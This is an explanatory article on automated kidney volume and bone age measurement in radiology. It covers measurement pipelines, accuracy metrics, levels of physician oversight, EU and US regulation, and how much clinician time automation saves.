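# Automated measurement in radiology and the physician's check on it

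## How a scan becomes a number in a report

Automated measurement in radiology is the use of software to work out the size of organs, tumours and other structures from medical images. Radiologists, the physicians who interpret scans, have long made these measurements by hand, such as by placing on-screen callipers across a lung nodule or tracing the outline of a whole organ. Software can now do much of this before a physician opens the examination, and can put the result in the draft report. A radiologist who can still inspect, change or reject that result before anyone uses it is a *physician in the loop*.

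The steps that lead from the scanner to a number in the report, and from there to a clinical decision, form a *measurement pipeline*. In autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease, for example, the total volume of both kidneys directly affects whether a patient receives a drug. The disease is inherited and causes fluid-filled cysts to grow in both kidneys for decades. About half of all patients need dialysis or a transplant by the age of 60, according to Caroli and Kline (2023) in *Abdominal Imaging in ADPKD*. The kidneys swell from early on, but blood tests of kidney function stay near normal for most of the disease's course and so give little warning. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted total kidney volume as a prognostic marker in 2016. Yet Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) report in *A Primer for Utilizing Deep Learning and Abdominal MRI Imaging Features* that 69% of the patients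 in a 2022 PKD Foundation survey had never had theirs measured. They attribute this partly to the time it takes to trace the kidneys.

| Stage | Who does it by hand | What software can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Image acquisition | Technologist | Flagging an implausible volume while the patient is still there |
| Choice of image series | Technologist, image analyst or radiologist | Sorting, converting and joining series |
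| Segmentation | Image analyst or radiologist | Marking the kidneys on every image |
| Calculation | Radiologist or analyst | All of it |
| Matching with earlier scans | Radiologist | Re-measuring old scans by the current method |
| Transfer to the report | Radiologist, by voice or keyboard | Filling the field directly |
| Interpretation | Radiologist | Computing a severity class |
| Treatment decision | Kidney specialist and patient | Nothing in the systems described here |

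### From the scanner to a marked organ

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) suits this disease because patients need repeated scans and MRI uses no ionising radiation. The kidneys move with breathing, so the technologist who runs the scanner coaches the patient to hold their breath. Very large kidneys may need two breath-holds, one for the upper abdomen and one for the lower. If the patient breathes in more deeply the second time, the two blocks of images overlap or leave a gap, and the measured volume will be wrong. Zhu and colleagues, who run such a pipeline in New York, suggest laying a 500 mL bag of saline on the patient's abdomen so that every scan contains an object of known volume. They also cite one study that excluded about 10% of its patients for poor image quality.

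An MRI examination produces several series of images that show the same organs with different contrast, so somebody has to decide which to measure. Zhu and colleagues leave out diffusion-weighted images, which are coarse and geometrically distorted, and average the volumes from the better series. Disagreement between series is also useful, because a much smaller kidney volume in one series may mean that part of the kidney lies outside the image. Software at this stage also puts slices in the right order, joins the upper and lower blocks, and discards duplicate slices so that the same tissue isn't counted twice.

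The next step is *segmentation*, which means marking which parts of the images belong to the kidney. A radiologist or trained analyst draws around the kidney on each slice, including the cysts but leaving out the central cavity where urine collects. This is simple in principle but slow. In *Estimation of Kidney Volumes in Autosomal Dominant Polycystic Kidney Disease*, Maggialetti, Dipalma and colleagues (2025) timed three radiologists on 130 kidneys. The senior reader needed 15 to 20 minutes per kidney, and the two junior readers needed up to 25 to 30.

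The software that replaces this work is usually a type of neural network called a U-Net. It labels each *voxel*, a three-dimensional pixel representing a small box of tissue, as left kidney, right kidney or background. Koukoutegos, Oyen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease severity*, trained one on computed tomography (CT) scans of 60 patients, and it processes a new scan in 16 to 18 seconds. People draw both the outlines the network learns from and the outlines researchers later test it against. At Zhu's centre, a first model drafts the outlines, a dozen experienced observers correct them, one radiologist checks the corrections, and the team trains the next model on the result.

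### Two ways to calculate the volume

The quick method treats the kidney as an ellipsoid, roughly the shape of a rugby ball:

volume = π/6 × length × width × depth

Maggialetti and colleagues average the kidney's length in the front and side views. Suppose a 40-year-old patient's right kidney is 152 mm long in one view and 148 mm in the other, which averages to 150 mm, and is 78 mm wide and 70 mm deep. Multiplying the three dimensions gives 819,000 mm³, and multiplying that by π/6 (about 0.524) gives a volume of 429 mL. A left kidney of 148 × 76 × 70 mm has a volume of 412 mL, so the total is 841 mL.

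The slower method needs a segmentation. Software counts the voxels inside the outline and multiplies by the volume of one voxel. A voxel measuring 1.5 × 1.5 × 4 mm has a volume of 9 mm³. If the segmentation of the same two kidneys contains 99,500 voxels, the total volume is 895,500 mm³, or about 896 mL. The two answers differ by 6.5% because an ellipsoid doesn't match the lumpy shape of cystic kidneys.

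Maggialetti and colleagues report how closely readers agree when they measure kidney volume by hand. They use the intraclass correlation, which compares disagreement between readers with the real differences between kidneys and reaches 1 when readers agree perfectly. It was 0.998 for tracing and 0.977 for the ellipsoid. These values are high partly because the kidneys ranged from under 150 mL to over 2,000 mL, and even a sizeable disagreement looks small against that range. A rough conversion from the published spread gives a typical reader error of about 20 mL per kidney for tracing and 75 mL for the ellipsoid, on kidneys that averaged about 730 mL. The ellipsoid saves 3 to 6 minutes per kidney.

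### Matching with earlier scans

An error of that size matters most when a physician is tracking how fast the kidneys are growing. Total kidney volume rises by roughly 2 to 5% a year, according to Colliander, Tupper and colleagues (2025) in *Are Image-Based Deep Learning Algorithms of Kidney Volume in Polycystic Kidney Disease*. Growth above 5% a year counts as a sign of rapid disease. If last year's report gave the example patient's kidney volume as 841 mL by ellipsoid and this year's gives 896 mL by voxel count, the record shows 6.5% growth, though the kidneys may not have changed.

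A change of reader can distort measurements just as a change of method can. Caroli and Kline describe a clinical trial in which replacing one reader with another shifted both the volumes and the growth rates. They consider the ellipsoid good enough for sorting patients by severity but too imprecise for follow-up; a trial that relied on such shortcuts would need four times as many patients to detect the same effect. Zhu's group therefore ignores the volumes in old reports and measures all the earlier scans again with the same model, reviewer and editing software. Few departments would have time for this if a person had to trace every kidney, so automation makes possible a step that people mostly skipped.

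### Transfer to the report

Radiologists spend most of their day using the *picture archiving and communication system* (PACS), which stores and displays a hospital's scans. They write reports in a separate program, usually by dictation. If the two aren't linked, the radiologist has to read a measurement, such as 896, from one screen and dictate or type it into the other. The number can be entered as 869, the values for the left and right kidneys can be swapped, or last year's figure can be recorded as this year's.

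DICOM, the standard format for medical images, includes a way to transfer measurements into a report without retyping them, called *DICOM Structured Reporting* (DICOM SR). A DICOM SR file holds coded findings instead of pictures: a volume, its unit, the organ it belongs to, and the images it came from. A shared template, TID 1500, fixes the layout so that one company's reporting program can read another company's measurements. The program matches the code to a field in the report and copies the value, which prevents typing errors but also copies any error in the measurement itself. Roth, Clunie and colleagues (2021), in *Multispecialty Enterprise Imaging Workgroup Consensus on Interactive Multimedia Reporting Current State*, say that direct transfer reduces transcription errors and speeds up reporting, but that most radiology departments did not yet use it.

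Most hospital record systems receive the report as plain text, and Berkowitz, Kwan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interactive Multimedia Reporting Technical Considerations* that the link to the source images is then lost. A kidney specialist who reads "896 mL" cannot tell which series the measurement came from. Berkowitz and colleagues want reports to record when an algorithm produced a finding and from which data, and they hold that the radiologist must review such findings before signing.

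### From volume to severity class to treatment

A volume of 896 mL means little until someone relates it to the patient's height and age. The usual tool is the Mayo Imaging Classification, which Irazabal and colleagues introduced in *Imaging classification of autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease* (2015). It divides the volume by height in metres and then asks what steady yearly growth since birth would have produced that result. Hu, Sharbatdaran and colleagues (2024), in *Improved predictions of total kidney volume growth rate in ADPKD*, give the formula:

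height-adjusted volume = 150 mL/m × (1 + yearly growth rate)^age

The 150 mL/m is the volume assumed for every patient at birth. Solving for the growth rate places the patient in one of five classes. For a 40-year-old patient, the boundaries between the classes are as follows.

| Class | Yearly growth | Height-adjusted volume at age 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | under 1.5% | under 272 mL/m |
| 1B | 1.5% to 3% | 272 to 489 mL/m |
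| 1C | 3% to 4.5% | 489 to 872 mL/m |
| 1D | 4.5% to 6% | 872 to 1,543 mL/m |
| 1E | 6% or more | 1,543 mL/m or more |

The example patient is 1.75 m tall, so the voxel count gives 896 ÷ 1.75 = 512 mL/m, which is class 1C, and the ellipsoid estimate gives 841 ÷ 1.75 = 481 mL/m, which is class 1B. Age affects the class just as much, since 512 mL/m would put a 25-year-old in class 1D and a 60-year-old in class 1B.

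The line that matters for treatment is between classes 1B and 1C. QxMD's *Predicting Renal Progression Mayo Classification* reproduces expert guidance that treats patients in classes 1C to 1E as at risk of rapid progression. Kidney specialists consider tolvaptan for these patients. The drug slows the growth of cysts, and US regulators approved it for this disease in 2018. In the example, a 6.5% difference between two respectable methods determines whether the patient is placed in 1B or 1C.

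The class can mislead even when the volume is exact. The classification covers only typical disease, with cysts spread through both kidneys. In the Mayo Clinic's original group of 590 patients, 52 had an atypical pattern (*Atypical Polycystic Kidney Disease as defined by Imaging*). The formula returns a class for such patients too, so a person has to check the images to rule out an atypical pattern. The growth rate is also a guess from a single scan. Hu and colleagues followed 36 patients for at least eight years, and 15 of them ended up in a different class from their first. The predicted growth rate differed from the true one by about 2 percentage points a year on average, more than the width of a class.

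### How researchers score the software

Research on these systems often uses three measures. The *Dice coefficient* measures the overlap between two outlines of the same organ, usually the software's and a person's. It is twice the volume they share divided by the sum of their volumes, and it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect overlap. The *mean absolute difference* is the average size of the difference between the two volumes, regardless of direction. If the software is 100 mL too high in one patient and 100 mL too low in the next, the average error is zero but the mean absolute difference is 100 mL. The *limits of agreement* are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, a range that contains about 95% of individual differences.

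*Comparison Between the Human-Sourced Ellipsoid Method and Kidney Volumetry Using Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial software with a nephrology professor's ellipsoid estimates in 32 patients. The intraclass correlation was 0.991, and the software's volumes averaged 159.5 mL higher. But the limits of agreement, calculated from the published confidence interval, are wide, at roughly −770 to +1,090 mL. A few very large kidneys (the largest pair totaled almost 7,000 mL) may account for much of that width. Nobody traced the kidneys by hand, so the comparison cannot show which method was more accurate.

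A high average Dice score can hide a serious error in a single scan. For example, software might score 0.97 on nineteen scans but find only a quarter of the kidney tissue in the twentieth, which gives that scan a Dice score of 0.40 and a volume 75% too low. The average over all twenty is still 0.94, which most readers would call excellent.

Something like this probably happened in Koukoutegos and colleagues' test on 28 patients from a second hospital. The mean Dice was 0.96, better than at their own hospital, but the mean volume error was 8.1% with a standard deviation of 29.9%. If 27 of the scans had a Dice of about 0.975 and a volume error of 2 or 3%, and in the last the software marked about 2.6 times the true volume, the means and standard deviations would match the published ones almost exactly. This is a reconstruction from rounded summary figures, not a documented case, but such a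 spread is hard to get without at least one very bad scan, and that patient's class could have been badly wrong.

Colliander and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of kidney volume software, covering 5,622 patients and 9,180 scans. Ten of the studies reported enough detail to combine, and their pooled Dice score was 0.953 (95% confidence interval 0.938 to 0.969). Most of the studies found a small average error in volume. MRI had the highest score, at 0.956, compared with 0.860 for CT and 0.795 for ultrasound. However, the CT figure matches the score of a single 2017 study, and two later CT programs in the review reached 0.961 and 0.979.

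The typical outline is very good on the scans that researchers have tried. It is less certain that the programs would do as well in another hospital, since only 21% of the studies tested their software on outside data. Accuracy also depends on how well the program suits the disease. TotalSegmentator, a widely used general tool for outlining organs, had a median Dice of only 0.45 on the polycystic kidneys in Koukoutegos's test. Colliander and colleagues concluded that the programs were technically sound but not ready for clinical use, although some hospitals, including the Mayo Clinic, were already using one routinely.

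## What it means for a physician to be in the loop

Suppose one radiologist opens a kidney scan, clicks a button to measure the volume, and watches the outline appear on the images. Another opens a draft report that already gives the volume as 896 mL and signs it. Both are in the loop because both could have changed the number, but the second may never have seen the software's outline of the kidney.

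Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, classify such arrangements by how much they leave to the machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The usual scale for automating the third stage, choosing what to do, has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to object before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts first and always informs the person afterwards, at level 9 it informs the person only when its own rules call for it, and at level 10 it acts without involving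 anyone.

Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. They would therefore judge a design by how people perform when using it: their workload, their understanding of what is going on, and whether they grow complacent or lose skill.

### Four arrangements

Measurement software can work in four main arrangements, which match the ten levels only roughly.

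| Arrangement | When the number enters the report | Who can catch an error first | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement on request | After the radiologist starts the tool and keeps the result | The radiologist who asked for it | 4 |
| Accept or edit | After a physician accepts or corrects it | The reviewing physician | 5 |
| Flagged cases only | At once, unless the software flags the case | A physician for flagged cases, nobody for the rest | 9 |
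| Software alone | At once | Nobody | 10 |

In the accept-or-edit arrangement, the software may leave the volume out of the report until the radiologist clicks to accept it, or it may fill in the field in advance, so that the number stays if the radiologist does nothing. The radiologist has to sign the report either way, so a hospital can truthfully say that both designs require a physician's approval. But when the field is filled in advance, one signature approves the volume along with everything else in the report. That is closer to level 6, where the computer goes ahead unless somebody objects.

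When physicians review only flagged cases, they are in the loop only for those cases. Safety then depends on how well the software detects its own failures. If it marks part of the liver as kidney and nothing triggers a flag, the incorrect measurement goes into the report without a physician checking it.

The ten-level scale misleadingly makes more automation look like less human control. Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously readers took the levels. If a program outlines both kidneys without help and a radiologist then inspects every slice and corrects any errors, the analysis is fully automatic, but the radiologist still controls the result.

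### What a real check requires

To verify an automated measurement, the physician needs more than permission to change the number. They also need the images with the software's outline drawn on them, enough time to go through them, the skill to recognise a wrong outline, and a practical way to correct it.

A physician who sees only the number can judge whether 896 mL is plausible but not whether it is right. If the software had missed a 60 mL cyst at the lower end of one kidney, it would have reported 836 mL, which looks just as plausible, and the example patient would have been put in class 1B instead of 1C.

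Sometimes even checking the outline isn't enough to catch an error in the volume. *Clinical Quality Control of MRI Total Kidney Volume Measurements* found that shifted slices and cut-off kidneys were common in 109 MRI examinations, and that such faults can be hard to see in the plane of the original images. An outline may fit the kidney on every slice and still give the wrong volume because the slices don't line up. To catch this, a reviewer has to look at the kidney from another direction or compare it with another series.

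At 4 mm per slice, a kidney 150 mm long covers about 38 slices. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each needs over a minute to look through them once, before correcting anything or opening a second series.

Skill matters because a reviewer can also make a good measurement worse. When Yang and colleagues compared commercial software with ellipsoid estimates, a trained clinician's volume estimates averaged about 100 mL lower than the professor's. A reviewer who habitually measures low might lower an accurate volume. Yang and colleagues warn that such underestimates could leave patients undertreated.

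A radiologist's power to change a result depends on how much time and effort the change takes. If the editing tool is clumsy, a radiologist who rejects a poor outline has to trace both kidneys by hand, which takes 30 to 60 minutes at the speeds that Maggialetti and colleagues recorded. A radiologist with a full list of examinations then has a strong reason to judge the outline good enough. A correction also has to carry through to every result that depends on it. If the radiologist retypes the volume but the severity class is still based on the old one, the report will be inconsistent.

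Signing a report is separate from verifying its measurements. A radiologist who signs takes responsibility for the whole report, including a measurement such as kidney volume, but the signature doesn't record whether anyone compared that volume with the images. A technologist can check the kidney outline, for example, and a radiologist can then sign the report relying on that check.

A department that wants evidence of verification has to separately record who opened the outline, on which series, and what the volume was before and after review. Even then, an unchanged volume is ambiguous, because the reviewer may have compared the outline with the images and agreed, or may have clicked "accept" without looking.

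### The Mayo Clinic's kidney volumes

The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, used an accept-or-edit arrangement when it introduced its own kidney software. Mayo Clinic's *Evaluation of the Total Kidney Volume AI Algorithm*, a public description of the project, says that a kidney volume enters the clinical record only if a radiologist who knows the software agrees with the measurement. *Clinical Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Magnetic Resonance-Derived Measurement* reports that 33 kidney specialists requested 170 measurements for 161 patients between November 2019 and January 2021. A radiologist and a technologist reviewed every measurement and edited the outline where they saw fit.

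They edited 84 of the 170 cases. In those 84, the software's volume differed from the edited one by −3.3% on average, so the software presumably tended to measure low. The edits changed the severity class in five cases.

The review seems to have achieved little for the effort. Two people reviewed 170 measurements, changed about half of them, and altered one severity class for every 34 reviews. The average correction was no larger than the usual disagreement between good measurements. In *Clinical Quality Control*, the choice of MRI series alone shifted the volume by about 3%, and earlier studies found that observers varied by 1.7% to 7.1%. *Automatically Measuring Kidney, Liver, and Cyst Volumes*, which describes a free web tool called TraceOrg, reports an average difference of about 5% between the tool's kidney volumes and manual ones.

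Five changes of class are about what small corrections would produce by chance. For a 40-year-old, the top of class 1C is 78% above the bottom, so a correction of 3.3% changes the class only of patients who were already very close to a boundary. If patients are spread evenly across the classes on a logarithmic scale, about 6% of them, or five of the 84, will cross a boundary.

But an average can hide a few large errors. If 79 of the edits had averaged −1% and the other five −40%, the overall mean would still be −3.3%. In that case the review would have prevented five serious mistakes, rather than mostly making small corrections to outlines. The published averages fit both possibilities. Also, not every change of class would affect treatment, since only the boundary between classes 1B and 1C bears on tolvaptan.

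The severity class is also too coarse to show whether an edit was worth making. A 3.3% correction can be as large as a year's growth, so reviewers who make it one year but not the next will distort the growth rate, just as a change of method does. Discretionary edits can therefore make the comparison between volumes worse even when they slightly improve each volume.

The Mayo figures support looking at every scan more strongly than they support correcting every small flaw. A reviewer can't know beforehand which scan contains a gross error, and a quick look is usually enough to find one. Many of the smaller edits probably made no difference to the patient. Some departments might save effort by reviewing only selected cases, though that brings back the problem of errors that nobody flags.

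The study gives less evidence of how well the reviewers checked. They edited the software's outlines instead of drawing their own, so the edited outlines were likely to agree with the originals. The 86 unedited volumes may have been right, or the reviewers may have missed errors in them, and only an independent tracing could show which. The software was also working under favourable conditions, in the hospital that had developed it. *Clinical Implementation* itself concludes that performance is maintained if the place of use closely matches the conditions of development. A reviewer would have had more errors to catch in Koukoutegos and colleagues' test at a second hospital, where at least one volume was probably far wrong.

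### Bone age and the users of BoneXpert

Bone age measures how mature a child's skeleton is, and physicians use it to investigate growth disorders. A radiologist normally compares an X-ray of the hand and wrist with an atlas of reference images and picks the closest match. The Danish company Visiana launched BoneXpert in 2009 to rate bone age without a radiologist.

The program finds the bones of the hand and wrist and estimates an age for each. It discards any bone that looks too unlike those it was trained on, or whose age is too far from the average (more than 2.4 years in children over seven). If at least eight bones remain, it averages their ages; otherwise it gives no age. As designed, this is the flagged-cases arrangement, with a radiologist needed only for the images the program rejects. Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric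 radiology*, report that it rejected about 3% of images in their own practice.

Researchers asked 282 European radiologists who used BoneXpert how they worked with it, and 97 replied, from 18 countries. One question, which allowed more than one answer, was whether they would let the program take over bone age rating completely.

| Answer | Share of the 97 |
|---|---|
| Yes, we already do | 33% |
| No, I look at the image for signs of disease | 60% |
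| No, I want to make sure that the bone age is right | 14% |
| I can't, because the law requires a radiologist to see every image | 13% |
| I can't, for reasons of payment | 2% |

Most of these radiologists still looked at the X-ray, but only 14% gave checking the number as a reason. The majority were looking for something BoneXpert doesn't report, such as a skeletal dysplasia (an inherited disorder of bone growth). Only 17 or 18% no longer looked at the image at all, so at least 15 of the 32 who had handed over the rating still looked at it.

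A physician can be in the loop for reading an image without checking the automated measurement taken from it. In many of these departments, nobody may be checking the bone age, even though a hospital manager who hears that a radiologist sees every hand X-ray might reasonably assume that somebody does.

The figures on overrides are consistent with this picture but do not prove it. Forty per cent of respondents said that they never overrode the program, and another 43% did so in fewer than 5% of cases. The program may be accurate enough to need few overrides. Its typical error was 0.63 years against a single human reader and 0.45 years against the average of six, and part of that error comes from the readers. But radiologists who never compare the number with the image would also never override it. Thodberg and colleagues take the 40% as a sign that the program is in effect working alone in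 some cases. A randomised trial of bone age software has examined a separate question, whether radiologists who do look at the image would notice a wrong bone age.

Two other results suggest that departments don't always hand over the task for the best reasons. In the half of the sample from smaller sites, 41% had handed over the rating, compared with 25% in the half from larger sites. Thodberg and colleagues suggest that larger specialist hospitals may see more children with bone disease. Only 6% of the respondents who had handed over the rating chose their department's own test of the software as an important reason for trusting it, compared with 20% of the others. These percentages represent only 2 and 13 people, but one would hope that those who had handed over the rating would cite their own tests more often than the others.

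The survey has limits. It went only to people at places that had already bought the program, two-thirds of them didn't answer, and Visiana staff were among the authors. It also relies on radiologists' own accounts of what they did, and I expect people to overstate how carefully they check.

### What the law requires

The main EU text on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence. The article applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), a medical AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess it before sale.

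The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* puts the main duty on the company that provides the system. The company must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

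For a kidney volume measurement, Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It doesn't require anyone to verify each measurement. It requires separate verification by two competent people only for remote biometric identification, and even there it allows exceptions. As worded, it might allow a design in which physicians see only flagged cases, if the risk were low enough.

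The hospital, as the organisation using the system, also has a duty under Article 26(2) to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, as the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* points out. These requirements cover much of what a real check needs, but neither article mentions time. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities.

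None of this applies to medical devices yet. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices were to apply from 2 August 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* reports that the EU's legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, concludes that the agreement settled a long argument and that AI-enabled medical devices do fall under the high-risk rules.

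That may not last, because a separate reform of EU device law would move medical devices to another part of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove requirements that overlap with device law. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December, and negotiations with the member states would follow.

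Supporters of the change say companies shouldn't have to meet the same requirement twice. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, though it represents German testing organisations and so has an interest in more testing. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) had objected to a similar plan earlier in the year, arguing that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose most of the duties attached to it.

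In the United States, software that analyses medical images counts as a medical device, and a company generally needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission to sell it. Most such products go through *clearance*, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clearance covers a stated *intended use*. If that use is to draw outlines that a trained physician reviews and edits, the company can't market the product as a replacement for the physician. But the agency doesn't generally regulate how physicians practise, so it usually won't know whether a particular radiologist looks at the outlines.

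The Mayo Clinic's project description shows how much legal weight the physician's check can carry. It calls the risk to patients minimal because "errors will be caught and corrected by the QC process", meaning a radiologist's review. It also says the software won't inform treatment without confirmation by an established procedure, which closely follows the wording of a US exemption for studies of diagnostic devices. But the description assumes that reviewers will catch the errors, and the later study counted only the errors they did catch.

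The radiologist who signs a report is generally responsible for its contents, including any numbers added by software. In a US malpractice case, the usual test is whether the radiologist acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. The hospital may share the blame, and the manufacturer may be liable if the product was defective. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly treat software as a product. A signature therefore helps settle who is responsible after an error, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checked the numbers beforehand. If software reports alone, no radiologist signs, so the hospital and the manufacturer have to agree in advance who is responsible for the result.

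### The case for and against autonomous measurement

In 1989 the growth specialist James Tanner called computerised bone age the way forward, "eliminating the all-too-fallible rater entirely". Thodberg and colleagues give several reasons why bone age suits this approach. An error in bone age is usually less dangerous than a missed cancer. The bones are clearly visible and don't overlap. Twenty-one bones in the hand each give an estimate, so an error in one does little harm. People find the task tedious and do it inconsistently, which matters when a physician wants to know how much a child's bone age has changed during treatment. A radiologist who adjusts some of the results reintroduces that inconsistency.

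If many physicians never override the software, it is already making the measurement by itself, and regulators should test it on that basis. Thodberg and colleagues argue that regulators should not approve a program solely on studies in which a physician helped it. They also want it to perform at least as well as a radiologist when it works alone, including on poor images, which it should either rate correctly or refuse. I find this convincing even for tools that nobody intends to run alone, because a physician's check can lapse without anyone noticing.

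The main objection is that an image contains more than the requested measurement. Thodberg and colleagues accept this, although some of them work for the company that built BoneXpert to replace the radiologist. They advise endocrinologists, the physicians who treat growth disorders, not to bypass radiologists, because a child with an unremarkable bone age may have a bone disease that the program doesn't check for. This is a reason to have a radiologist look at the image, but not to have the radiologist rate the bone age again.

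Autonomous measurement is harder to justify for kidney volume. The number can affect whether a patient receives a drug, many patients also have liver cysts next to the kidney, and there are two kidneys to measure instead of 21 bones. An MRI examination still offers some of the same protection because it contains several series. *Clinical Quality Control* used five series per patient, and inspecting the outlying measurements and excluding the faulty ones cut the average variation between series from 4.6% to 3.2%. Software could compare the series without a physician, but the comparison wouldn't reveal atypical disease, which somebody still has to look for in the images.

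## How much time automation saves, and whose time it is

A physician who checks an automated measurement uses up part of the time the software saved. How much is left depends on how often the software needs correcting and on who did the measuring before.

### What researchers time

Studies of time savings use four different intervals.

| Interval | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Measuring time | Making one measurement, including any corrections |
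| Interpretation time, or reading time | Looking at the images and working out what they show |
| Reporting time | From opening the examination to signing the report, with any interruptions |
| Turnaround time | From the end of the scan to the final report, with the wait in the queue |

Automation can get some patients their results sooner without saving radiologists much time on each scan. Batra and colleagues (2023) timed a US radiology department before and after it began using software that moved urgent chest scans up the queue. Average turnaround fell from about 60 to 48 minutes, but average reading time hardly changed, from 26 minutes 30 seconds to 26 minutes 18 seconds. The figures come from a review by Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*.

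A shorter queue may not help the patient if the delay is elsewhere. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a large randomised trial in England of software that put suspicious X-rays first. The number of patients who had their CT scan within the recommended maximum of 72 hours was 241 with the software on and 236 with it off.

Reporting time is the easiest interval to collect, because hospital computers log when a radiologist opens and signs each examination. But the logged time includes interruptions, such as phone calls. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) examined 441,276 logged readings of breast X-rays from Norway's screening programme. The longest lasted 4 hours and 47 minutes. The researchers assumed that anyone who took over ten minutes had been interrupted or had forgotten to log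 out. Dropping those readings, 0.6% of the total, lowered the average from 48 to 41 seconds, while the median stayed at 25 seconds.

### A simple model

For a single measurement, the sum is short:

time with automation = time to check + share needing correction × time to correct

Automation saves time when the result is lower than the time the measurement takes by hand.

Kidney volume is a favourable case for automation because manual tracing is slow. Taylor, Thomas and colleagues, in *An Artificial Intelligence Generated Automated Algorithm to Measure Total Kidney Volume* (2024), timed the work at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, UK. Tracing both kidneys by hand took 56 minutes on average over 64 scans. After the laboratory installed the software, trained analysts needed 8.5 minutes to load, correct and finalise each of 33 scans. That saves 47.5 minutes per scan, or 85%.

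The 8.5 minutes include both checking and correcting, and Taylor and colleagues do not separate the two. The spread gives a clue, however. The standard deviation was 9.2 minutes, larger than the average itself, so most scans must have been quick and a few slow. A three-minute check of every scan, with a 21-minute correction for 26% of them, would fit both figures:

3 + 0.26 × 21 = 8.5 minutes

This split is a reconstruction, but it helps show what would happen if the software did worse on another measurement. The table compares it with an invented example, a lung nodule that a radiologist can measure by hand in 15 seconds. Checking the software's measurement of the nodule takes 8 seconds, and correcting it takes 20.

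| Share needing correction | Kidney volume (56 minutes by hand) | Lung nodule (15 seconds by hand) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 35% | 10 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 60% | 16 minutes | 20 seconds |

The kidney software would save time even if it were wrong on most scans. When about a third of the nodule software's measurements need correcting, it no longer saves time, and above that rate it slows the radiologist down.

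The model covers one measurement that somebody would have made anyway. Software that also detects nodules can give the radiologist more nodules to check. Having the radiologist check only flagged cases reduces this work. In a Korean comparison of ways to use nodule software, this arrangement had the shortest average interpretation time, 143 seconds (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

The Sheffield comparison may overstate the time saved. The 56 minutes come from research scans that one operator traced with a pen tablet, while several analysts handled the 33 later scans as part of routine care. Research tracing may be slower because it is more careful. But the radiologists Maggialetti and colleagues timed needed at least 30 minutes for two kidneys, so the saving would still be large.

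### Analysts' time and physicians' time

In Sheffield, the analysts who had traced the kidneys also corrected the software, so the time saved was theirs. Taylor and colleagues say that a trained observer, such as a radiologist or a radiographer (the technologist who takes the images), must always review the result. Whose time automation saves depends heavily on which of them does the review.

Suppose a hospital measures 200 kidney scans a year. Measuring them by hand takes its analysts about 187 hours. With the software, checking and correcting the measurements takes about 28 hours. If the analysts do the checking, they save 159 hours and the radiologists' work doesn't change. If a radiologist does it, the analysts save all 187 hours and the radiologist has 28 hours of new work. The hospital saves the same number of hours either way, but a radiologist's time costs more than an analyst's,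 and the second arrangement adds work for the people the hospital may have hoped to relieve.

The software saves no tracing time at a hospital that never measured kidney volume, and most patients in the survey that Zhu and colleagues cite had never had theirs measured. For patients like these, it adds 8.5 minutes of work per scan instead of saving 47.5. The measurement can guide their treatment, which may well justify the added time.

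Physicians can also hand slow measurements to other staff without waiting for better software. Guidelines on lung nodules call for measuring their volume with semi-automated software, which is more precise than callipers but slow. *Reporting radiographers and their role in thoracic CT service improvement* (Holland, Spence and colleagues, 2020) describes how experienced chest radiologists in Nottingham trained radiographers to do this part of the report and remained responsible for checking their work.

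Studies that change the person and the tool together are hard to interpret. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung screening software, includes a study in which two radiographers using the software took a median of 3 and 5 minutes per scan, while radiologists without it took 10. But the radiographers worked in a laboratory and the radiologists in a clinic, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the software.

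### Chest CT

Radiologists reading a chest CT scan often have to find lung nodules (small spots that may be early cancer), measure them, and compare them with earlier scans. Most of the larger time studies are about software for this task.

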